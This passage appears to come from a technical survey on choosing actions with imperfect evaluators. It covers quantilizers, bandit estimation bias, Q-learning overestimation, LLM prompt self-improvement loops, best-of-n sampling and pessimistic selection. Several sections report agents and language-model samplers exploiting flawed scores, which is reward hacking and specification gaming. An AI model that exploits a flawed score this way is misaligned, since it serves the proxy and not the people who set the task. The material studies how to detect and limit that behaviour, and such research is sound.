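A quantilizer limits the influence of extreme scores more directly. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score, keeps the highest-scoring actions that make up a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in their original proportions. The trusted distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At q = 1 the agent samples from the trusted distribution unchanged, and as q approaches zero it approaches argmax over the actions that the distribution includes.

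Sampling from the top fraction q of the trusted distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. If every action does some amount of harm, zero or more, that its score leaves out, the expected harm is at most 1/q times its original level. In the examples from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

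Suppose a trusted distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans. The plan with the highest score causes 1,000 units of harm that the score doesn't reflect, and the others cause none, so the average harm is 1 unit. Argmax chooses the harmful plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it with probability 1%, so its expected harm is 10 units. Raising the harmful plan's score by a million points wouldn't change this, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking, but softmax would then be almost certain to choose that plan.

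Taylor also proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest average score of any rule that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. It does so by raising the top-scoring actions to that limit until the probabilities sum to 1. A rule that raises any action above the limit has a weaker guarantee, because all the hidden harm might come from that action.

But with heavy-tailed errors, reducing q eventually leads to worse choices. The table shows the results of sampling from the top fraction q of a very large set of actions, with the same true values and errors as before.

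| Fraction q | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, t-distributed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 3% | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 1.89 | 1.22 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.24 |

The designer would have to know the shape of the tail to find the best q. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare quantilization to picking at random from a heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody can identify the rotten one. But they point out that lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. They also ask where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their hidden cost.

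The guarantee requires the average hidden cost under the trusted distribution to be small, but individual actions in it may be unsafe. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, interprets this to mean that people demonstrating a task may leave a requirement out of the score only if their demonstrations usually meet it. Scores must also not understate true value by too much. For example, if half the demonstrated plans had a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden cost of 1,000, the average cost would be zero, but a quantilizer might keep only the costly half. Carey proves that when hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. When benefits are unlimited but the cost of each action is capped, either imitation or argmax has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

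Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, training agents to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of finishing quickly, and in Hopper it rewarded leaning forward instead of moving forward. In Video Pinball, it omitted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise these scores exploited the flaw in every task and did worse than the quantilizers. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. The trained agents only approximated the ideal quantilizer, and they learned from a limited sample of demonstrations.

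Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The limit of 1/q applies to each choice separately, so over ten choices with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. An agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but then it needs a trusted distribution over plans.

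## When choices feed back into the evaluator

When an agent keeps learning, its choices produce the data that train its evaluator. If the agent tries an overrated action and observes the reward, the action's score falls toward its true value. But many evaluators also learn from their own scores. Training on the highest of these scores adds overestimates to the training data, because the highest score tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse).

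### Averages that come out too low

When an agent learns only from the rewards it observes, its average for each action tends to be too low. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017), Nie, Tian and colleagues proved this for a broad class of choice rules that includes argmax, ε-greedy and posterior sampling. In their simplest example, an agent tries each of two actions once and then repeats the one with the better result, or action 1 if they tie.

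Suppose both actions succeed half the time. In a quarter of runs, action 1 fails on the first try and action 2 succeeds, so the agent drops action 1 and its average stays at 0. In the other runs, the agent tries action 1 again. Its expected average after the second try is 0.75 if the first try succeeded and 0.25 if it failed. Over all runs, action 1 averages 0.4375, which is 0.0625 too low, and so does action 2. This happens because the agent is more likely to retry an action after a success than after a failure, so further tries pull high averages back toward 0.5 more often than low ones.

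Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula. If the agent tries an action N times and its average reward is m, the total reward is m × N. Each try is worth v on average, whatever led the agent to make it, so the expected total is v × E[N]. Rearranging gives

E[m] − v = −Cov(m, N) / E[N].

The average is therefore too low whenever higher averages go with more tries.

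This does not remove the optimizer's curse. In the example, the higher of the two final averages has a mean of 0.69, which is 0.19 too high, even though each action's own average is too low. Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading because the paper's result covers only an action and a stopping time that the analyst fixed in advance. Stopping after a good result pushes averages up. For example, an agent that repeats one of these actions until its first success records an average of 0.69. Shin and colleagues also prove that lil'UCB, a version of UCB designed to find the best action, always overestimates the action it finally reports.

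The direction of the bias can depend on which results an analyst looks at. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe a company that tests prototypes and approves one as soon as its average revenue crosses a threshold. The averages are too high over all tests, but too low among the prototypes the company drops. A manager who assumed that every estimate was inflated would dismiss the dropped prototypes too readily.

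The errors can be large in short experiments. Nie and colleagues simulated two actions worth 1 and 0.75 with noise of standard deviation 1. Under argmax, the bias was −0.32 after 16 rounds and −0.20 after 1,000, because the agent often never returned to an action it had dropped. One repair, sample splitting, draws two rewards at each step and uses one to guide later choices and the other only for estimation. Another adds Gumbel noise to the scores and uses the resulting choice probabilities to correct the estimates. This second method removed at least 82% of the bias in every short simulation and reduced the mean squared error.

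Posterior means from a correct prior need no correction when the agent uses past results to choose its actions, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for the same actions and results, however the past results influenced those choices.

### Q-learning and its own maximum

The problem is different when part of the training signal comes from the evaluator itself. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation, or state, s. After taking an action, it receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′, and moves the old score a small step toward the target

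r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Only r is an observation. The other term is the evaluator's own highest score.

Suppose every state offers three equally good actions and each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The highest score is then 0.85 too high on average, as in Smith and Winkler's example. With γ = 0.9, the target one step earlier is too high by 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. If the scores in that earlier state also have fresh noise, their maximum is too high by 0.77 + 0.85 = 1.62, and the target before that is too high by about 1.45. The overestimate B keeps growing along the chain until

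B = 0.9 × (0.85 + B),

which gives B = 7.65. This is nine times the error from a single maximum, and the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) would be 99 at γ = 0.99.

The calculation assumes that the noise never averages out. Q-learning converges to the correct values if it has a separate table entry for every action, the learning rate falls suitably, and the agent keeps trying every action. Before it converges, it can severely overestimate them. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, used a grid of nine squares where each ordinary step gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random and reaching the goal gives 5. The correct value of the starting square is about 0.36, but Q-learning estimated about 14.75.

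In another experiment, a neural network was trained to balance a pole on a cart, with no randomness in the rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the starting state was worth about 181 and the network overestimated it by about 1,459. With γ = 0.97, the overestimate was only about 3.5 and the agent performed just as well. Lowering γ limits how far errors accumulate, but the agent then gives less weight to later rewards, so on some tasks it will no longer learn the best policy.

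Errors that all actions share leave their order unchanged, so the harm comes from errors that differ between actions. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) designed a task where going right ends the game with a reward of 0, while going left leads to eight actions with noisy rewards that all have the same mean. If this mean is −0.1 and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the highest reward from trying each of the eight actions once averages 0.68, so going left looks better than going right even though it is slightly worse on average.

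When Lan and colleagues changed the mean to +0.1, the overestimate led the agent to go left. Further tries confirmed that going left was better, and Q-learning found the best policy fastest. A method that underestimated values settled on a worse policy. So overestimation can serve as exploration if the agent then tests the actions it overrates.

### Repairs and their own biases

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this overestimate in 1993, and Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning as a fix in 2010. With this method, the agent keeps two sets of scores, Q₁ and Q₂, trained on different experiences. When it updates Q₁, it uses Q₁ to pick the best action in the next state and Q₂ to score that action. It swaps the roles when it updates Q₂. This applies sample splitting inside the learning rule and removes the overestimate.

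In *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, Zhu and Rigotti (2021) explain why this method underestimates values instead. If the two sets of scores are independent and unbiased, the target contains, on average, the true value of the action that Q₁ picked. Q₁ sometimes picks an action that isn't the best, so this average is below the best action's value by the expected regret of the pick.

Another repair takes the minimum of several scores for each action before taking the maximum over actions. Lan and colleagues calculate the resulting bias for M equally good actions and N estimators whose errors are independent and uniform between −τ and τ. Before discounting, it is

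τ × (1 − 2t), where t = M! / [(M + 1/N) × (M − 1 + 1/N) × … × (1 + 1/N)].

With three actions, the bias is +0.50τ with one estimator, +0.09τ with two and −0.16τ with three. With 18 actions, the bias doesn't fall below zero until there are five estimators. The best number of estimators therefore depends on the task, and using too many replaces an overestimate with an underestimate.

A softmax target replaces the maximum with the average of the scores, weighted by their softmax probabilities. The table compares the repairs for two actions whose true values differ by a given gap. Each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the entries show how far, on average, the estimate is from the better action's true value.

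| Gap between actions | Maximum | One picks, one scores | Minimum of two, then maximum | Softmax, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.36 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.24 | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.16 | −0.54 | −0.13 |

All three repairs can underestimate. Double estimators do so whenever the actions differ enough in value to matter but not enough to make the choice obvious. Softmax overestimates when the actions are nearly equal in value, and underestimates when they are far apart because it gives weight to the worse action. As the agent learns and the noise disappears, so do the errors in the other columns, but softmax at β = 1 with a gap of 1 still underestimates by 0.27, so β has to rise here too.

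Underestimates compound just as overestimates do. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's grid, double Q-learning estimated the value of the starting square at about −7.6 instead of 0.36. Zhu and Rigotti's method, which estimates the bias by comparing successive versions of a single set of scores, gave about −6.7. In many methods for training robots, including soft actor-critic, a separate policy network chooses the action, and the minimum of two critics' scores is used as its value. If the policy network did not favour actions whose scores happened to be too high, the minimum of two independent scores with unit noise would be 0.56 too low on average.

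### Deep double Q-learning

The standard fix for neural networks has been Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016. It uses the current network to pick the action and an older copy to score it. The copy has many of the same errors, so the two sets of scores are far from independent.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained two sets of scores, each learning from targets that the other helps compute. The sets share most of one network but have separate output layers and learn from different batches of experience. Nagarajan and colleagues compared this method with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, training each method five times per game. They measured overestimation as the gap between predicted and actual discounted rewards.

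Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The new method reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games, performed better in 47, and had a 31% higher aggregate score. It also updated its networks half as often, which could have slowed the build-up of errors. But when Nagarajan and colleagues removed this difference in an 11-game test, the new method still overestimated less than Double DQN.

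Making the two sets of scores more independent reduced the overestimation further but didn't improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the agent often underestimated action values, and its aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's instead of 31%. Giving each separate network its own store of past experience lowered the estimates further and made the agent play much worse. Two networks that share layers can learn useful features from each other's data, and that benefit may be worth some remaining bias.

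### Learning from a fixed dataset

Some agents have to learn from a record of past choices without acting, because experiments would be dangerous or expensive. Q-learning can run on such a record, but its target uses the maximum score over all actions, including any that the record lacks. The network still produces scores for those missing actions, and the record has no rewards that could correct these scores.

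Suppose a robot's log contains only action A, which pays 0.5 at every step and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 5. The network has no data on action B, which is in fact useless, but it always scores B one point higher than A. The score of A then settles where

A = 0.5 + 0.9 × (A + 1),

so A = 14. An agent that could act would take B, receive nothing and lower B's score. Once B scored below A, the estimate for A would return to 5. With a fixed log, going over the data again only repeats the error, as does collecting more data from robots that always choose A.

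The fixes for random noise help little here. If a second network also scores B one point above A, double estimators and the minimum of two scores both give 14 again. Softmax at β = 1 gives 11.6. Taking the minimum helps only when the networks disagree about B, which is more likely if their errors are random than if both networks generalise in the same way.

A more direct solution is to limit the target to actions in the log. Softmax with a KL penalty does this if its reference distribution matches the logged actions. B then has a reference probability of zero, so it gets no weight and A's estimate is correct. However, the agent cannot then discover that an unlogged action is better. Exploration has no value here, so posterior sampling loses its main advantage.

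### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

A language model can improve its own instructions by proposing changes and keeping any that score better on a small selection set of questions. Hu and Tang (2026) studied this procedure in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each of 20 generations, the model saw some of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The program scored them on the selection set, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. Hu and Tang measured real progress on 600 separate questions.

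Their main experiment, planned before the runs began, covered sorting questions by type (the TREC dataset), sorting banking customers' messages and solving school maths problems. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on the separate questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the banking task with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the separate questions fell by 0.6 points.

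Noise and poor proposals both contributed to the gap. With 16 questions, the typical error in the measured difference between two versions was roughly 4 to 11 points, which was larger than most real improvements. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace. A larger selection set led to better final instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256, but it made no clear difference on the maths problems.

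The loop used the same selection set in every generation, so the current instructions kept any lucky score. Suppose a version is right 60% of the time but gets 12 of the 16 selection questions right, or 75%. A rewrite that is right 65% of the time will typically get 10 or 11 and be rejected. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their data fit the idea. With 16 questions, changes accepted in the first generation overstated their benefit by an average of 9.1 points. Changes that replaced an already selected version overstated it by an average of 5.2 points, as expected if they had to beat a score raised by luck. But the study did not isolate lock-in as the cause.

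Lock-in may have protected the loop from bad changes. In an exploratory test with three runs per condition, drawing new selection questions in every generation doubled the number of accepted changes, and the real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. An inflated score for the current version makes that version harder to replace, which can help when most proposals are harmful.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter tests directly. One accepted a change only if it was statistically significant. Another chose the best rewrite on half the questions and required it to win on the other half too. A third used shrinkage, with a prior based on earlier runs, and accepted a change if its estimated true benefit was positive. If the candidates' errors are independent, this amounts to requiring a measured gain above

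−μ × e²/s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s is the standard deviation of those effects and e is the typical measurement error. With μ = −5 points, s = 5 and e = 8, a change would need a measured gain of 12.8 points. If e were 2, it would need only 0.8.

On single decisions with 16 fresh questions, the shrinkage rule raised accuracy by 0.28 points per decision, while accepting the top scorer whenever it beat the current version lowered accuracy by 0.47. The shrinkage rule did better mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, though more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. Over complete runs that reused the questions, none of these rules reliably beat plain argmax. With 16 questions, the shrinkage rule finished 2.1 points behind argmax on average and the two-stage test 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically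 significant. The significance test lost 7.4 points on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one because it rejected nearly every change, including the good ones.

The same overstatement appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which started from instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on the banking task, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, started from a one-sentence instruction on the banking task and reported a gain of 18.8 points, when the real gain was 1.2.

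Measuring the progress correctly was easier than improving the choices. Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and, for loops with 16 selection questions, cut the typical error in that estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had already used to test rewrites.

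## Measurements on language models and robots that pick among candidates

A language model has too many possible responses for an evaluator to score them all, so in practice the choice rule applies to a sample of them. Best-of-n draws n candidates from a reference distribution, usually the model itself, and keeps the one with the highest score, which makes it argmax over a random set of actions. Soft best-of-n draws candidates the same way but chooses among them with softmax. At β = 0 this is a single draw from the reference, and at very large β it becomes best-of-n. As n grows with β fixed, the result approaches the reference reweighted by exp(β × score). Reward training with a KL penalty has the same optimum, so sampling can imitate that training without changing the model.

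The imitation can require many candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that when responses are made of independent pieces, selecting among whole responses takes exponentially more candidates as the responses get longer. Selecting each piece separately takes far fewer, but the evaluator then has to score every piece.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference

Suppose that no two responses have the same score, and let u be a response's score percentile under the reference, from 0 to 1. All n candidates fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n × u^(n − 1). The KL divergence from the reference is the average logarithm of this density. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

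KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) credits Beirami and colleagues with showing that this expression is an upper bound for best-of-n. The bound is 0.64 for 4 candidates, 3.33 for 75 and 5.91 for 1,000. The size of the scores doesn't affect it, because best-of-n uses only their order.

Best-of-n also cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference, since the response has to appear among the n draws. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore applies with q = 1/n, and best-of-n multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most n.

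A limit on distance doesn't show whether the selected responses are better. In 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, for instance, true quality rose and then fell as n grew.

### Why true value can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed when this happens. Let v(u) be the average true value of responses at score percentile u. The expected true value under best-of-n is

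V(n) = ∫ v(u) × n × u^(n − 1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight moves toward the highest percentiles. In one of their examples, v(u) is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. True value then rises up to about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. V is 0.19 for one candidate, 0.68 for 12 or 13, 0.27 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000.

They prove that, as selection strengthens, expected true value either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking.

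The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded true value. Suppose the lower half of responses by score are wrong, the next 40% are right, the next 9.9% are wrong and the top 0.1% are right. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, the expected true value of best-of-n, V(n), has no more turning points than v(u), the true value at score percentile u. V(n) therefore turns at most once if v(u) turns at most once.

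Khalaf and colleagues' guarantee covers best-of-Poisson, a variant they introduce, but they acknowledge that it does not extend to soft best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates and keeps the best. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it closely approximates softmax over the whole reference distribution, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher than softmax's at the same average score.

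### Finding the turning point

At the turning point, the derivative of V(n) is zero, so

∫ v(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n − 1) du = 0.

HedgeTune, an algorithm proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, solves this equation numerically. It needs a sample of responses, each scored by both the evaluator and a trusted measure of true value. It converts the evaluator's scores to percentiles, estimates v(u) from the paired scores, finds the n that satisfies the equation and rounds it. In the example with u¹² × (1 − u), the solution is about 12.5.

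For soft best-of-n with a fixed n, HedgeTune searches for the β at which a slightly sharper choice stops raising the average true value. At that β, the covariance between percentile and true value, weighted by the selection probabilities and averaged over sets of candidates, is zero. This search is harder and can be numerically unstable.

HedgeTune works without the language model's probabilities, but it needs the true values, which best-of-n was meant to make unnecessary. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating it once with a better evaluator that is too expensive for everyday use.

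The researchers tested the approach in two settings. In the first, a language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and they reversed the top scores so that better summaries in that range scored lower. They measured how often the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned β did about 10% better than best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates.

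The second, more realistic setting used 12,600 responses to each prompt from a small language model, and a "gold" reward model stood in for true value. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's preferences, in some cases with 25% label noise, and compared the rules on 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n grew, most clearly when the training labels were noisy or few. In others it fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all. In a few runs the score recovered late.

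Where the gold score under argmax rose and then fell as the number of candidates n increased, softmax with a well-chosen β reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat. Softmax made the choice of n matter less, but it did not beat argmax with the best n.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

In robotics, researchers can control exactly how an evaluator goes wrong. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it in simulation on 60 cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark (20 tasks at three levels), in which a robot must handle objects correctly and avoid obstacles and human hands.

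At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator, acting as the verifier, predicted the next five control steps of each movement and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot followed the chosen movement for five steps and then chose again.

The researchers added errors only to the verifier. One version added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. Each case ran ten times per setting, for a total of 600 episodes. A safe completion is an episode in which the robot finishes the task without violating a safety constraint.

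With only one candidate, and so no selection, 43.8% of episodes were safe completions and 10.3% had violations. The table gives the results with 75 candidates. The softmax columns use the β that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each error.

| Verifier error | Argmax: safe completion | Argmax: violations | Softmax: safe completion | Softmax: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
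| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 7.2% |

Even with a faulty verifier, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%, pooled over the three errors. The errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

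Some groups of tasks got worse with more candidates. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With noisy positions, completion of a soda-can handover task fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results because they showed the effect, and some of the samples are very small. The human-safety group had 50 episodes per setting and the soda task had only 10. A rerun of the human-safety group with 18 repetitions per case showed a similar fall, from 77% to 64%. An obstacle-avoidance group had also declined, but the pattern was weaker in the rerun.

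The human-safety result is also not a textbook case of reward hacking, because the average predicted score fell between 30 and 75 candidates too. A clearer case came from the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions, where the predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202 while the same movements' score in the accurate simulator fell slightly, from 0.0229 to 0.0217. The number of episodes completed safely fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

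### What softmax changed for the robot

Khattar and colleagues divided the scores by their typical spread among candidates, so at β = 8 a candidate that scores one spread higher than another is about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen. For 75 normally distributed scores, softmax starts to resemble argmax at β = √(2 ln 75), or about 2.9. Softmax was therefore quite sharp at the settings that worked best for the two arm errors, and probably chose mostly among candidates near the top. Very soft selection, at β = 0.5, lost most of the gain over no selection.

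The improvement from 47.8% to 52.2% is promising but uncertain, because the typical error in this difference would be about 2.9 points if the episodes were independent, and because β = 8 was one of four values tested on the same cases. Softmax with a faulty verifier also did better than argmax with a perfect one, so avoiding the verifier's errors may not fully explain the improvement. Even the perfect verifier looked only five steps ahead, and the movement with the best short-term score may not be the best for the whole task.

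A safety filter would not have solved the problem either. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 40 of the cases with noisy positions and kept only the candidates that the verifier predicted to be safe. Choosing the one that scored best on task progress led to an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates and in 161 when there were 75. A larger sample contains more high-scoring movements that the verifier predicts to be safe but that break a constraint, and a filter that uses only the verifier's predictions cannot remove them.

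Changing the weights on safety and progress to match the more reliable part of the score helped in the human-safety group, where safe completion at 75 candidates reached 43 of 50 episodes, compared with 34 for softmax with the original weights. But when the simulated arm responded too weakly, new weights fitted on three cases lowered safe completion on the other 57 from 54.2% to 48.8%. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose slightly.

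### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods reduce the influence of scores that are likely to be wrong. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores under the reference distribution π₀. For any choice probabilities p, the average error in the chosen score is at most

ε × √(Σ p(a)²/π₀(a)).

For best-of-n without ties, the square root is n/√(2n − 1), which is about 6 for 75 candidates and 16 for 512. An evaluator that is accurate on typical responses can therefore be badly wrong about the one selected. Zhang and colleagues penalised the logarithm of the same sum to control heavy-tailed rewards.

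Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit this sum with a χ² penalty proportional to the sum minus 1. Maximising the average score minus this penalty gives each response a weight proportional to its reference probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. Responses below the threshold get no weight. Above it, the weight rises linearly with the score, whereas in softmax it rises exponentially. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0, the square root of the sum is only 1.15, however many candidates the program draws. The average score is also lower, about 0.67 compared with 0.99 for the best of 75.

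Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n eventually gets worse on some problems as n grows, while their method, InferenceTimePessimism, does not get worse with more candidates. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy levelled off. They also prove that any selection method has a regret of at least ¼ × ε × √C on some problems, where C measures how rare the best responses are under the reference. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, this minimum is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

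In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this method too conservative because it restrains the whole distribution instead of the responses that look suspicious. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network's prediction error is larger on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of this error from each response's score and then use argmax.

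The table shows their results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. It lists the best accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy at 512 candidates. They trained the network only on GSM8K questions. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
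| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty improved both the peak result and the result with many candidates on all three sets. But on the two harder sets, the program did best when it chose the most familiar response without using the reward model. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a higher score to a long wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, while the penalty favoured a short correct one that did.

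Hsu and colleagues adjust the caution of their method for each prompt by moving between the exponential weights of softmax and the linear weights that Huang and colleagues use.

### Tail calibration

Another approach keeps argmax but limits the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues measure tail excess, the average true value of the highest-scoring responses minus the average over all responses to the same prompts. If it is negative, the responses the evaluator scores highest are worse on average than a random pick. The top of the ranking matters most because best-of-n hardly uses the rest. With 64 candidates, half of the winners come from above roughly the 99th percentile.

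They applied the measure to public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 13 reward models on five tasks. For the top eighth of scores, tail excess was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in code generation. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest with 2 candidates and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

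To test a remedy, the researchers used half of the prompts to decide whether to limit the number of candidates and where to set the limit, then measured accuracy on the other half. They compared this with soft best-of-n, using percentiles as scores and a β tuned on the first half. Relative to the best of 32, the limit gained 0.85 points on average over all 65 combinations and soft best-of-n gained 0.68, a difference within the margin of error. In the six combinations with negative tail excess, the gains were 9.24 and 9.16 points. As in the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, tuning the number of candidates for argmax worked about as well as tuning β.

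Tail excess predicted very well where a limit would help, but so did ranking accuracy, which is how often a reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, tail excess scored 0.98 and ranking accuracy 0.97. Both require correct labels. The spread of the highest scores needs no labels, but it predicted poorly, scoring 0.36.

The way a program presents responses to the evaluator can also make selection fail. Gui and colleagues had the Tulu-3 reward model score 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem. When the question was included, accuracy did not clearly decline as the number of candidates grew. When the reward model saw only the answer, presented as if a user had written it, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and fell by 6.0 points by 256. Accuracy again did not clearly decline when a placeholder replaced the question in the normal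 conversation format, so the missing question alone does not explain the failure.

A test with few candidates cannot rule out faults that appear with many. Suppose a fault affects only the top 0.1% of scores. The highest-scoring candidate out of 32 falls in that range about 3% of the time, so the fault may go unnoticed. With 1,000 candidates, the chance rises to 63%.

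## Environments that respond to the choice probabilities

In almost every example so far, an action's true value stayed the same however often the agent took it. That value can change when other people or programs predict the agent and act on their predictions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the results favour careful driving. But once such cars are common and known to be careful, some drivers cut in front of them. Careful driving is then slower than the experiment suggested and loses some of its safety benefit.

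In these environments, the value of an action depends on all of the agent's choice probabilities. The proof that argmax is best for a single decision assumes that the actions' values stay fixed when the probabilities change, so it does not apply here.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

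Suppose the predictor knows the agent's choice probabilities but not which action the agent will draw. It makes its own draw from the same probabilities and fills the opaque box if the result is one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability p, so the two actions are worth

v(one-box) = 1,000,000 × p

v(two-box) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000.

Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more at every p. An agent with accurate scores that uses argmax therefore takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and earns 1,000. Averaged over both actions, the agent's expected value is

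V(p) = 1,000 + 999,000 × p.

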